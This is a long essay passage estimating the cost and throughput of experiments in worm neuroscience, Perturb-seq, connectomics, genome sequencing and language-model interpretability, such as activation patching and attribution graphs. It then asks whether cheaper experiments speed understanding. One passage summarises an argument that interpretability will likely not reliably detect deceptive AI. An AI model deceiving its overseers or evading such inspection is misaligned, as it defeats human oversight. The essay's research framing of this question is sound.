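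Two datasets from 2025 are larger. X-Atlas/Orion, from the company Xaira, contains 8 million cells and covers the protein-coding genes in two cell lines. Tahoe-100M contains 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines exposed to about 1,100 drug treatments. It has 40 times as many cells as Replogle's dataset, but its roughly 55,000 combinations of treatment and cell line are only five or six times the number of genes in Replogle's. Many of the treatments are the same drug at different doses, so the number of distinct interventions grew by even less.

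The cost per gene depends mainly on the cost per cell. If we assume, for illustration, that preparing and sequencing a cell costs between 20 cents and $1, then 2.5 million cells would cost $500,000 to $2.5 million, or about $50 to $250 per gene. This is similar to the cost of activating a worm neuron, though one Perturb-seq experiment makes thousands of interventions at once.

### The price of a map

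A connectome or a genome sequence contains no interventions, so its price is per neuron or per genome. Schons gives the following costs for connectomes, adjusted for inflation:

| Animal | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| Worm (1986) | $16,500 |
| Fruit fly | $214 |
| Larval zebrafish | $100 |
| Mouse or rat | About $1,000 |

Zanichelli and colleagues call the costs for the worm, fly and zebrafish "best estimates" of the whole process, from preparing the tissue to correcting the map. The worm's figure of $16,500 is the least certain because the project finished four decades ago, and it does not come from the project's accounts. The total of about $5 million, spread over the project's 15 years, comes to $330,000 a year, which is a believable budget for a small team with an electron microscope.

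At $214 per neuron, the fly connectome would have cost about $30 million in total. Proofreading took 33 person-years, which at $200,000 per person-year would account for less than a quarter of that. So although proofreading was slow, most of the money apparently went to other work.

In a mouse, proofreading takes over. A complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more to correct, compared with half an hour or less for a fly neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would cost to map all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, breaks the estimate down by stage:

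| Stage | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the images | $300 million | 5 years |
| Aligning images and tracing neurons by computer | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

Payne puts proofreading at more than 95 per cent of the cost. That is about right for the top of Wellcome's range, but at the bottom proofreading is 86 per cent. Wellcome's estimate comes to $115 to $315 per neuron, well below the $1,000 that Schons gives for rodents. At $1,000 per neuron, mapping the whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion. The $1,000 probably reflects the small pieces of rodent brain that people have mapped so far, while Wellcome's estimate assumes an industrial operation.

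Newer forecasts are far lower. Google's program PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, and Schons compares this with about 800 in the Wellcome estimate. An 84-fold improvement would cut the cost of proofreading from $7–21 billion to between $83 million and $250 million, roughly the cost of imaging. If people need to do only minimal proofreading, Schons expects each mouse connectome to cost $30–90 million, after an initial $150–250 million for equipment.

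Barcoding could eliminate proofreading. Researchers alter neurons so that each one makes its own combination of proteins, which lets them recognise pieces of the same cell without tracing it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of $7 million per mouse brain if this works, after $10 million for equipment. Payne expects the cost to fall at least a hundredfold from the Wellcome figure, though he has a reason to be optimistic because he works at E11 Bio, the non-profit developing the barcodes. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain by any method, and estimates range from $7 million to $22 billion depending on how much of the work people still have to do.

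Genome sequencing shows that such a fall is possible. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome at the centres it funded. The cost fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $525 in May 2022, a factor of about 180,000. The fastest decline began around January 2008, when the centres switched to machines that read many pieces of DNA in parallel. These figures include labour, chemicals and wear on the machines, but leave out the development of new technology and most of the analysis. The $525 is therefore the cost of one more genome for a laboratory that already has everything it needs, and is not comparable with the Human Genome Project's $3 billion budget.

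### Interventions on a network

The standard intervention on a language model is called *activation patching*. A researcher takes a value from one run of the model and inserts it into another. With the Dallas example from earlier, it works like this:

1. Run the model on "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and save all the activations. The model answers "Austin".
2. Run it on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answers "Sacramento".
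3. Run the Oakland sentence again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the Dallas run.
4. Measure how far the model's preference has moved from "Sacramento" towards "Austin".

If the preference changes a lot, that activation carries information about which state the sentence is about. The researcher then repeats steps 3 and 4 for the next activation. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with groups of features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features during the Dallas sentence and turned on the "California" ones, the model output "Sacramento".

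Every patch requires a *forward pass*, meaning that the model processes the whole prompt once. In a forward pass, each of the model's parameters (mostly weights) takes part in about two arithmetic operations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. So the cost is easy to estimate:

cost of one patch = 2 × parameters × tokens ÷ operations per second × price per second

Ameisen and colleagues give their computing needs both in operations and in hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Dividing the operations by the time gives about 500 trillion useful operations per second. The table uses that speed, a prompt of 50 tokens and an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip.

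| Model size | Time per patch | Patches per chip-hour | Patches per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.0004 seconds | 9 million | 3 million |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.014 seconds | 257,000 | 86,000 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 0.2 seconds | 18,000 | 6,000 |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, a patch costs about a thousandth of a cent. One chip running all year could make over two billion patches for about $26,000. The larger models don't fit in one chip's memory, but splitting the work among several chips leaves the total chip-hours about the same. Research code often uses the hardware much less efficiently, but even if a patch cost ten times as much, it would still be more than 100,000 times cheaper than activating a worm neuron. Patching requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't do it on a model that a company keeps private.

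Each patch is cheap, but models have so many activations that the total cost can be substantial. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 2 million neurons. Each neuron has a separate activation at each of the 50 tokens, so there are 100 million possible patches for a single prompt. Running them all would take about 390 chip-hours and cost nearly $1,200.

Researchers can avoid most of this with *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of every patch at once. It relies on the gradient, a number that tells how much the output would change if an activation changed very slightly:

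estimated effect = (activation in the Dallas run − activation in the Oakland run) × gradient

For example, if a neuron's activation is 2.5 in the Dallas run and 0.5 in the Oakland run, and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is (2.5 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.6. The model needs one forward pass for each sentence and one *backward pass*, which calculates the gradients for all the activations together. This takes three or four times as long as a single patch, which reduces the 390 chip-hours to less than a tenth of a second.

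The formula can be inaccurate because it assumes that the network responds linearly. Some neurons, for example, have no effect until their input crosses a threshold. Just below the threshold, the gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no effect even if the real patch would have a large one. A sensible procedure is to use the estimates to choose a few hundred promising activations and then patch those individually, though this will miss some that the formula wrongly scored near zero.

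If one part of a network can take over when another fails, patching either one alone may show little effect, so detecting their role can require patching both together. Testing every pair of those 100 million activations would take 5 quadrillion patches and cost around $58 billion for one prompt, so someone still has to decide which combinations to try.

### The cost of the tools

Researchers learn little from patching a neuron that does several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate parts of the model using features that are easier to interpret. They estimate that this takes about 210 H100-hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 for one with 9 billion. At $3 an hour, that is about $630 and $11,500.

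Training cost rises with the number of features and the amount of text. The estimate for the 9-billion-parameter model is based on 5 million features and 3 billion tokens. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues used up to 30 million features and about 16 billion tokens. If each feature needed the same compute per token as in the smaller model, training the Haiku transcoder would have taken about 120,000 H100-hours and cost roughly $370,000. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size, so the true figure could be several times higher. These amounts exclude failed runs and salaries.

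The features then need labels. Researchers can show a language model passages that activate a feature and ask it what the passages have in common. In *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), a team at the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features this way would cost $1,300 with an open model and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is less than a cent per feature in both cases. At the same rates, 30 million features would cost between $26,000 and $170,000.

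These are fixed costs, like the cost of microscopes in a connectomics laboratory. A $370,000 transcoder costs $370 per prompt if people use it on 1,000 prompts, and 37 cents per prompt if they use it on a million.

The tools are also imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for a small research model matched the model's next-token prediction in only half of their test cases. The team also found numerous mistakes in their feature labels when they studied how Claude adds numbers, where they could check the labels against every possible sum. For example, they had thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expected labels for vaguer subjects, such as refusing a request, to be worse.

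### How long it takes a person to understand one prompt

Once the transcoder exists, software can draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features that contributed to the model's answer and how they influenced one another. This takes about one backward pass per active feature. A 50-token prompt with around 100 active features per token therefore requires about 5,000 passes. For a 70-billion-parameter model, those would take a minute or two on one H100 and cost about ten cents.

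Reading the graph takes much longer. The full graph can have millions of connections, and even after the software removes the less important parts, hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain. A person has to work out what the features mean, group related ones, propose an explanation and test it with interventions. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that this took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

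Taking "a few hours" to mean three, the yearly output of one researcher is as follows:

- 2,000 hours ÷ 3 hours = about 670 prompts.
- A quarter of 670 = about 170 prompts explained.
- $200,000 ÷ 670 = about $300 per prompt, or $1,200 per prompt explained.

The result depends on how researchers spend their time. If each attempt took two hours, a researcher would explain 250 prompts a year, and if each took five, only 100. A researcher who spent three hours on each success but gave up on failures after one hour would explain about 330. All these figures are for a researcher who does nothing else, such as writing papers or improving the tools.

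Lindsey and colleagues caution that even their successful explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they judged for themselves which explanations were satisfying. Their prompts were also short, whereas modern models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. If the effort grew in proportion to length, a 5,000-word text would take 100 times as long to analyze as a 50-word one. That would be 300 hours of work, or about $30,000, for a one-in-four chance of a satisfying result.

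At $100 an hour, one hour of a researcher's time costs as much as 33 hours on an H100, which is enough to run 8.6 million patches on the 70-billion-parameter model. In this kind of work, each intervention costs almost nothing, and nearly all the money is spent on people's time deciding what to test and interpreting the results.

### What automation has changed

Researchers automated the experiments first, and by 2023 they had programs that patched a model's components one after another and kept only those that mattered for a given task. Ameisen and colleagues point out that these programs identify the important components but not what they do.

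More recent systems also attempt the explanation. MAIA, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2024, is an AI agent that proposes what a neuron in an image model responds to, creates pictures to test the idea and revises it. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as one of six main orientations in the field, and discuss guardrails for it and ways to combine automated analysis with human judgement.

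It is harder to establish how far automation has reduced Anthropic's few hours per prompt. For comparison, connectomics researchers have measured the effect of automating part of a skilled job. Huang and colleagues found that their program for correcting the male fly's map could deliver 90 per cent of the value of one proofreading procedure while cutting its cost by 80 per cent.

If AI assistance did the same for attribution graphs, the three hours per prompt would fall to 36 minutes and the success rate from 25 to 22.5 per cent. One researcher could then try about 3,300 prompts a year and explain about 750 of them, four and a half times as many as in 2025, at roughly $270 per explained prompt. With a system that needed only five minutes of human checking per prompt, the researcher could explain about 5,400 a year.

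The comparison may be too favourable, because the program could learn from the many neurons that proofreaders had already corrected. Interpretability researchers have no similar collection of accepted explanations. An AI agent could instead test its explanations with thousands of patches for a few cents, but this would help only if it chose tests that a wrong explanation would fail. Ameisen and colleagues' checks suggest that the choice matters. Across 20 prompts, the influence between features that their graphs predicted had a correlation of 0.72 with the effects they measured when they switched features off. In related tests, their predictions were much less accurate for layers far beyond the one they changed.

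### Throughput and cost compared

The table collects the estimates. The prices for worm neurons, genes and network patches depend on the assumptions above and could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but an error of that size would hardly affect the gap between a patch and a biological intervention. The last two rows are the right comparison for interpretability as people practised it in 2025. An explained prompt then cost more than activating a worm neuron or suppressing a gene, although it also delivered more than a single measurement.

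| System | What the count refers to | Throughput | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm nervous system | Activating one neuron and recording the others | About 32,000 a year for one laboratory | $17–170 |
| Human cells (Perturb-seq) | Reducing the activity of one gene | About 10,000 in one large study | $50–250 |
| Connectome | Mapping one neuron | 139,255 in about five years (fly) | $100–214 in small animals, about $1,000 in rodents |
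| Human genome | Sequencing one more genome | Many in parallel on modern machines | $525 (2022) |
| 70-billion-parameter network | Patching one activation | About 2 billion a year on one chip | About $0.00001 |
| Language model, short prompt | One person studying an attribution graph | About 670 per researcher-year | $300 |
| Language model, short prompt | One explanation that satisfies the researcher | About 170 per researcher-year | $1,200 |

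## When experiments became cheap, did understanding come faster?

Patching one activation in a network costs at least 100,000 times less than activating one neuron in a worm. What that saving is worth depends on how much faster people come to understand a system when they can run more experiments on it. The *throughput elasticity* expresses this as the percentage by which the rate of understanding rises when throughput rises by one per cent. For large increases, the formula is:

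speed-up = (increase in throughput)^elasticity

At an elasticity of 1, ten times as many experiments bring understanding ten times as fast. At 0.5, the same speedup takes a hundred times as many experiments, and at 0, extra experiments don't speed up understanding at all. The table shows how a 100,000-fold increase in experiments would affect work that otherwise takes 30 years.

| Elasticity | Speed-up | Time needed |
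|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 30 years |
| 0.1 | 3-fold | 9.5 years |
| 0.3 | 32-fold | 11 months |
| 0.5 | 316-fold | 5 weeks |
| 1 | 100,000-fold | Under 3 hours |

Raising the elasticity from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces most of a decade to less than a year. Errors in estimating the increase in throughput matter much less. At an elasticity of 0.2, overestimating that increase tenfold inflates the estimated speed-up by a factor of only 1.6.

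Nobody has measured how much faster understanding comes when experiments get cheaper. A clean measurement would need a field in which experiments became much cheaper while everything else stayed the same, and a way to measure how much people understood. No known case meets both conditions, but in several, experimental throughput rose enormously or had no practical limit.

### A processor with nothing hidden

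In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Another team had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on that map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The simulation can run old video games, and Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were three behaviours of an animal.

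Engineers know how the chip works, so there was a correct answer to compare the results with. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and uses an arithmetic unit to change numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful analysis would recover at least some of this hierarchy.

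The main experiment removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. Each of these does a small job, such as forming part of an adder, that some games need at start-up and others don't, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" as if it specialised in that game.

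The other methods did little better:

| Method | Result | How it compares with the real processor |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Matching each transistor's activity to the screen | A few transistors respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | None of the five examples shown has a direct role in setting brightness |
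| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Several influences between regions | Some are real, but in Pitfall the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals exist, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

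Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data is "in no way sufficient" for understanding a brain. There are good objections to applying this conclusion to neural networks, several of which they raise themselves. Their simulator was too slow to run the games for long, so they simulated only the start-up, which uses a narrow range of the chip's functions. They chose "classic" methods that students learn and deliberately applied them naively. Processors also differ from brains in many ways, though most of the differences should make a processor easier to understand.

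They also chose not to write their own programs for the chip, because neuroscientists can't make a brain do only one thing. They say removing transistors could have produced more meaningful results if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers can come much closer to isolating one operation, for instance by comparing two prompts that differ in one word, with "Dallas" in one and "Oakland" in the other.

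The study therefore shows that more data adds very little when the methods and behaviours stay fixed, but it doesn't show how far a team could get by inventing new experiments along the way. Jonas and Kording expect that a correct hypothesis about the structure would be "reasonably easy to test". Unlimited throughput makes testing easier, but researchers still have to come up with the hypothesis.

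The chip also shows a problem with using whole-system prediction as an endpoint. The wiring map and the known behaviour of a transistor were enough to simulate the processor perfectly, without any of the methods in the table. With a neural network, this kind of prediction is possible from the start, because anyone with the weights can run the network and see what it does. In interpretability, whole-system prediction therefore has to mean prediction from an explanation that people can use without running the model on every input.

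### Genes became cheap to read

Genome sequencing became about 180,000 times cheaper between 2001 and 2022. If cheap data quickly led to understanding, biologists should have learned the functions of genes much faster.

In *Darkness in the Human Gene and Protein Function Space* (2018), Sinha, Eisenhaber and colleagues looked for this acceleration by searching the scientific literature from 1901 to 2017 for gene names. They divided each paper among the genes it mentions, so a paper that names gene A seven times and gene B three times adds 0.7 to A's total and 0.3 to B's. A gene's total is a rough measure of how much biologists know about it.

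In 2000, 526 human proteins appeared in the literature for the first time. In 2017, only 186 did, although biologists were publishing twice as many papers a year. The number of first appearances had risen every year between 1980 and 1999, so the trend reversed almost exactly when the human genome became available.

Part of the decline has a simple cause, which is that unmentioned proteins were running out. Humans have between 20,000 and 23,000 protein-coding genes, and 17,824 had appeared in the literature by 2017. If the yearly number of newcomers fell in a straight line, about 11,400 had appeared before 2000. We can then work out the chance that a protein nobody had mentioned would make its first appearance that year:

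| Assumed number of genes | Chance in 2000 | Chance in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| 23,000 | 4.5% | 3.5% |

The chance hardly changed. If sequencing had become 10,000 times cheaper by 2017, these figures imply an elasticity between about −0.03 and 0.03. The data don't show that discovery collapsed, but they give no sign that cheap sequencing accelerated it.

Attention also moved to non-coding RNAs, molecules that cells copy from DNA but don't translate into protein. First mentions of them rose from 22 in 2000 to 386 in 2017. First mentions of proteins and non-coding RNAs combined barely changed, from 548 in 2000 to 572 in 2017. Of the proteins ever mentioned, 27 per cent accounted for 94 per cent of the protein literature. Sinha and colleagues see no scientific or financial reason for the neglect of the other proteins and suspect that the way funders choose projects discourages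 work on them.

A first mention is also a weak sign of understanding. PIG-K and GAA1 are parts of the same molecular machine, which attaches proteins to fatty anchors. Biologists needed five papers and less than three years to discover PIG-K and explain what it does. They discovered GAA1 in 1995 but didn't establish its role until 2014, after about 15 more papers.

### Deleting every gene was not enough

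Sequencing only reads a genome, whereas most of interpretability's advantage comes from interventions. Yeast is a better comparison, because biologists have deleted almost every one of its genes.

Wood, Lock and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden in plain sight*, count a protein as characterised if a database links it to an informative biological process, such as DNA replication. When biologists finished sequencing budding yeast in 1996, they had no indication of what more than half of its genes did. Roughly a decade later the characterised share had reached 77 per cent, but it took another decade to reach 82 per cent. An unknown gene's chance of gaining a known role each year fell from about 7 per cent in the first period to about 2 per cent in the second, even though laboratories had had the near-complete set of deletion strains since 2002.

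Wood and colleagues say that about a fifth of proteins remain uncharacterised in budding yeast, fission yeast and humans, though their detailed counts are a little lower, at 17, 13 and 16 per cent respectively. In fission yeast, the number of uncharacterised genes has since fallen from 676 in 2018 to 616 in December 2025, according to the database report *PomBase in 2026*. At that pace, characterising the rest would take more than 70 years.

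The deletions themselves worked well. Only 34 per cent of the budding yeast strains grow abnormally in standard laboratory conditions, but by 2008 researchers had exposed them to many different chemicals and environments and found that 97 per cent of genes mattered for growth in at least one. Knowing that a cell grows badly without a gene is not enough to establish what the gene does, and ten years later at least one gene in eight had a demonstrated effect on growth but still no known role.

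These figures can't be turned directly into an elasticity either, because biologists explained the easy genes first. In fission yeast, 29 per cent of the characterised genes are essential in favourable laboratory conditions, so deleting one has an obvious effect, compared with only 4 per cent of the uncharacterised genes that also occur in more distant species. Discovery would probably have slowed as the harder genes remained, regardless of throughput. There is also evidence that throughput helped at first. *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* (2023) finds that the number of newly mentioned yeast genes rose sharply during the 1990s, to about 300 a year, and then fell steeply. That rate could not have lasted long in an organism with roughly 6,000 genes.

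Wood and colleagues suspect that many of the remaining genes matter only in situations that laboratories seldom recreate, such as living inside an insect. If so, biologists need more varied experiments, and running many more of the usual ones will not help much.

### The smallest genome

In 2016, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium called JCVI-syn3.0, which has fewer genes than any other organism that can grow on its own in the laboratory. The team started with a synthetic genome of 901 genes, disrupted genes at random to see which the cell needed, and removed most of the rest. Of the 473 genes that remained, 149 had no known specific function. *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome* (2019) divides these into 84 with a general description, such as "membrane protein", and 65 whose function was completely unknown.

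Later researchers have reduced the number mostly by reasoning and computation. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, asked what functions an engineer would expect a cell to need and looked for genes that might provide the missing ones. A 2022 review, *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism*, describes a computational study that proposed functions for 66 of the 149, including 24 possible transporters (proteins that carry substances through the cell membrane).

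The latest count comes from Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*. They started with 56 proteins that still had no informative description and predicted functions for about a quarter of them, leaving roughly 42. The right comparison is with the original 65 genes, not the 149, because the count of 56 left out genes that already had a general description. In ten years, then, biologists have proposed functions for about a third of the least understood genes in the simplest cell available.

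Mushegian and colleagues inferred most of the new functions by comparing the proteins' predicted shapes with shapes that biologists already understand. One protein resembles a bacterial toxin that destroys RNA, yet the cell grows poorly without the protein, and nobody knows why. Several others look like enzymes that have lost the parts they would need to work.

Few laboratories study this organism, so ten years of slow progress are weak evidence of what a large field could do. The case is still useful because researchers had already intervened on nearly every gene and knew that the cell needed it. An interpretability researcher who finds every neuron that affects an answer would be in much the same position.

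Even so, biologists could make useful predictions without knowing what every part did. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* (2023) describes a simulation of a close relative, JCVI-syn3A, that generally reproduced experimental findings even though 30 essential genes had no known function. This worked because biologists already understood most of the cell's chemistry from other organisms. Interpretability researchers have far less knowledge from other systems to draw on.

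### Where throughput paid off

The clearest gains came in wiring maps, where the labour per neuron fell from hundreds of hours for the worm to about half an hour of proofreading for the fly. A wiring map is a collection of measurements, so making and checking them faster completes the map sooner.

The whole process has to speed up, however. In the Wellcome Trust's estimate for a mouse brain, most of the money goes on proofreading, so making imaging ten times cheaper would save only 1 to 3 per cent of the total.

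Protein structure is another success. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Finding that shape used to require laborious experiments. Biologists now have a much better parts list, with predicted shapes for the proteins of entire organisms, including every one used in the work on the minimal cell.

Structure prediction has less often revealed what a protein does. *The Pfam protein families database* (2024) describes a machine-learning search that suggested relatives for 94 fission yeast proteins biologists had been unable to place in a family. Curators checked the suggestions, partly by comparing predicted shapes, and confirmed only four human and five budding yeast proteins as direct counterparts. *ECLIPSE* (2026) compared about 3.5 million proteins from strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with an atlas based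 on AlphaFold's database. For 9 per cent of them, no close relative in the atlas had a known function. A protein's shape helps biologists work out its function mainly when they already understand a similar protein.

### Access or inference?

Some researchers think these cases reflect a general lack of reliable ways to get from observations to explanations, in both neuroscience and interpretability. Ba adds that the theory neuroscience is missing seems to have become "even more elusive" as experimenters moved away from tightly controlled studies, even though they record far more than before.

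The argument came up in 2025 in response to *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). Neel Nanda wrote that studying an advanced model's internals will probably not give researchers high confidence that it is honest. Networks mix several concepts in the same neurons, the tools introduce errors, and it is very hard to prove that a search for deception has missed nothing. He made an exception for a future in which AI systems do enormous amounts of the research, because he didn't feel able to predict what they would achieve.

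A former neuroscientist agreed in a comment on the post, writing that many people in interpretability seem to assume neuroscience would be solved if researchers could easily access neural activity, intervene at will and run many more experiments. The commenter considered these important advantages but did not think they "get past the fundamental issues". They expected interpretability to learn more from neuroscience's failures than from its successes.

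The commenter was probably Adam Shai, co-founder of the research organisation Simplex, since a later participant in the thread addresses him by name. Shai spent more than a decade in experimental neuroscience, where he trained rats and recorded their brain activity. He was more positive in *Understanding intelligence*, an interview by Mahalingam (2025). He said that interpretability has in many ways overtaken neuroscience, and he called the fast exchange between theory and experiment "an unprecedented opportunity". But more experiments alone can't settle what an explanation of such a system should look like, which he said researchers still don't know.

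The comment describes the fundamental issues only as similar to Nanda's. Nanda's hardest problem, proving that nothing has been missed, applies mostly to understanding a whole system. Someone who wants to know how a model finds the capital of Texas doesn't need to rule out a hidden mechanism elsewhere.

Zhimin Hu and colleagues give a more detailed account in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, from November 2026. They describe the same gaps in reasoning in both fields:

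| The gap | In brains | In artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| A unit that responds selectively may not be the right thing to study | Groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex still carry information about a task after researchers exclude the selective ones | A unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to its importance |
| Information may be present but unused | Researchers can read an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it | Language models encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require |
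| A part may have an effect without having the role it seems to have | Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a zebra finch singing properly, but birds recover from permanent damage to it | When researchers remove one component, later ones can partly compensate |

Hu and colleagues also warn that results depend on how they are measured. Activation patching, for example, can give different answers depending on how researchers alter the input and score the output. If the score is misleading, running more patches will not correct the error.

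One example shows how a few well-chosen interventions can settle a question. When a mouse prepares to move, neurons in both halves of its brain become active. Each half might keep its own plan, both might hold copies, or they might depend on each other. Researchers briefly silenced one half and found that its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse was due to move. So either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

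The mouse experiment supports both sides. The researchers had to work out which comparison would separate the explanations, and no amount of recording would have replaced that reasoning. But they also needed a way to silence either half of a living brain at a chosen moment, which neuroscientists lacked for most of their field's history. Adam Marblestone argues for better tools in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, where he calls for making neuroscience technologically more powerful.

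Olah's best answer to the sceptics is that some explanations of networks have already passed demanding tests. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* cites researchers who removed trees or windows from generated images by silencing particular neurons, and others who made a game-playing network blind to one kind of enemy while it kept its other skills. In 2021, Cammarata and colleagues went further by writing a large part of a network from scratch, based on their understanding of it, and inserting their version into the model. Jonas and Kording had proposed a very similar test for neuroscience, in which researchers understand a region of the brain if they can replace it with a synthetic part.

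Explanations have had practical uses too. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University lists cases in which findings about a network's internals led to better designs, including improved image models.

These successes show that inference from good access can work, but not how often it does, because researchers publish the cases that turned out well. One participant in the discussion of Nanda's post claimed that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. The reported successes and this claim could both be accurate if a few parts of a network are unusually tidy.

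Cheap experiments also let researchers catch poor inferences sooner. A neuroscientist who misreads a result may need a year to discover the mistake, while an interpretability researcher can retest the idea that afternoon. So an elasticity of zero seems too pessimistic for explaining a single behaviour, even though the gene data come close to it.

### A range for each endpoint

Suppose researchers spend part of their time running experiments and the rest choosing them and interpreting the results. If experiments become 100,000 times faster and the other work doesn't speed up, nearly all the experimental time disappears, but the time spent choosing and interpreting remains.

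| Share of time spent on experiments | Speed-up | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 0.06 |
| 80% | 5-fold | 0.14 |
| 95% | 20-fold | 0.26 |

The model could underestimate the speedup from very cheap experiments, because they can replace some of the thinking. For example, a program can try every component in turn. AI systems that propose and interpret experiments would also shorten the remaining work, but that gain wouldn't come from higher throughput. The model could also overestimate the speedup, since it assumes that researchers learn as much from each cheap experiment as from an expensive one.

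The ranges below are judgements that combine this model with the historical cases.

| Endpoint | Elasticity | Speed-up from 100,000 times the throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Parts list | 0.5–1 | 300- to 100,000-fold |
| Wiring map | 0.5–1 | 300- to 100,000-fold |
| Mechanism of one behaviour | 0.05–0.3 | 2- to 30-fold |
| Prediction of the whole system | 0–0.2 | 1- to 10-fold |

For parts lists and wiring maps, the elasticity is close to 1 when machines do nearly all the work, and lower when people have to check the output. For a catalogue of a network's features, it is more likely to be near the lower end, because different methods can divide the same activity into different features, and researchers have to choose which division to use.

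The range for a single mechanism starts just above the value implied by the gene data, because sequencing is not an intervention and biologists had already explained the easiest genes. It ends slightly above the highest value in the model to allow for automated searches.

The evidence is weakest for whole-system prediction. Researchers would have to explain a very large number of mechanisms and their interactions, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Patching every pair of activations already takes too much compute for a single prompt, so even 100,000 times the throughput might make little difference.

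All these ranges are averages over a very large increase in throughput. The elasticity is higher for smaller increases, because experiments still limit the pace of the work. In the model, if researchers spend 80 per cent of their time on experiments, the elasticity is 0.74 for the first doubling, 0.55 for a tenfold increase and 0.14 for a 100,000-fold increase.

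## Is calendar time meaningful, or can more researchers replace years?

A project can finish sooner if its experiments are cheaper or if more people work on it. The hypothetical Project A took five people ten years. If the work could be divided evenly, 250 people could do the same 50 researcher-years in about ten weeks. People disagree about whether adding researchers can shorten real projects this way.

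One view is that calendar time is meaningless because only work produces results. If three people spend a decade of evenings on a problem, the decade reflects how little anyone worked on it, and we learn almost nothing about how hard it was. This view implies discarding the biological decades and keeping only the researcher-years.

The other side holds that some work has to happen in order. Proofreaders couldn't correct the fly's map until software had traced its neurons, and the software couldn't trace them until Davi Bock's team had sliced and photographed the brain. A *serial step* is one that cannot begin until another has finished. Extra people can't do such steps at the same time, so a long enough series of them will take years even with more researchers.

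### How much faster is a bigger field?

Economists have tried to measure what extra researchers add, because new ideas drive economic growth. Many growth models once predicted that economies would grow faster and faster as they employed more researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised countries didn't fit this prediction, and proposed a model that did. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write its central equation as follows:

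growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure through productivity, *I* is the research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out. The exponent λ is the *parallel-research exponent*, which gives how much faster research goes when more people work at once:

speed-up = (increase in people)^λ

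With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. With an exponent of 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed, because the square root of 4 is 2.

Suppose 25 people would need ten years to solve a problem, which is 250 researcher-years. If the exponent λ is 0.5, 100 people would solve it in five years, but they would use 500 researcher-years. So the problem doesn't have a fixed size in either years or researcher-years. Its size is fixed if we measure it as the number of years multiplied by the number of people raised to the power λ, which is 10 × 25^0.5 = 50 for the small team and 5 × 100^0.5 = 50 for the large one.

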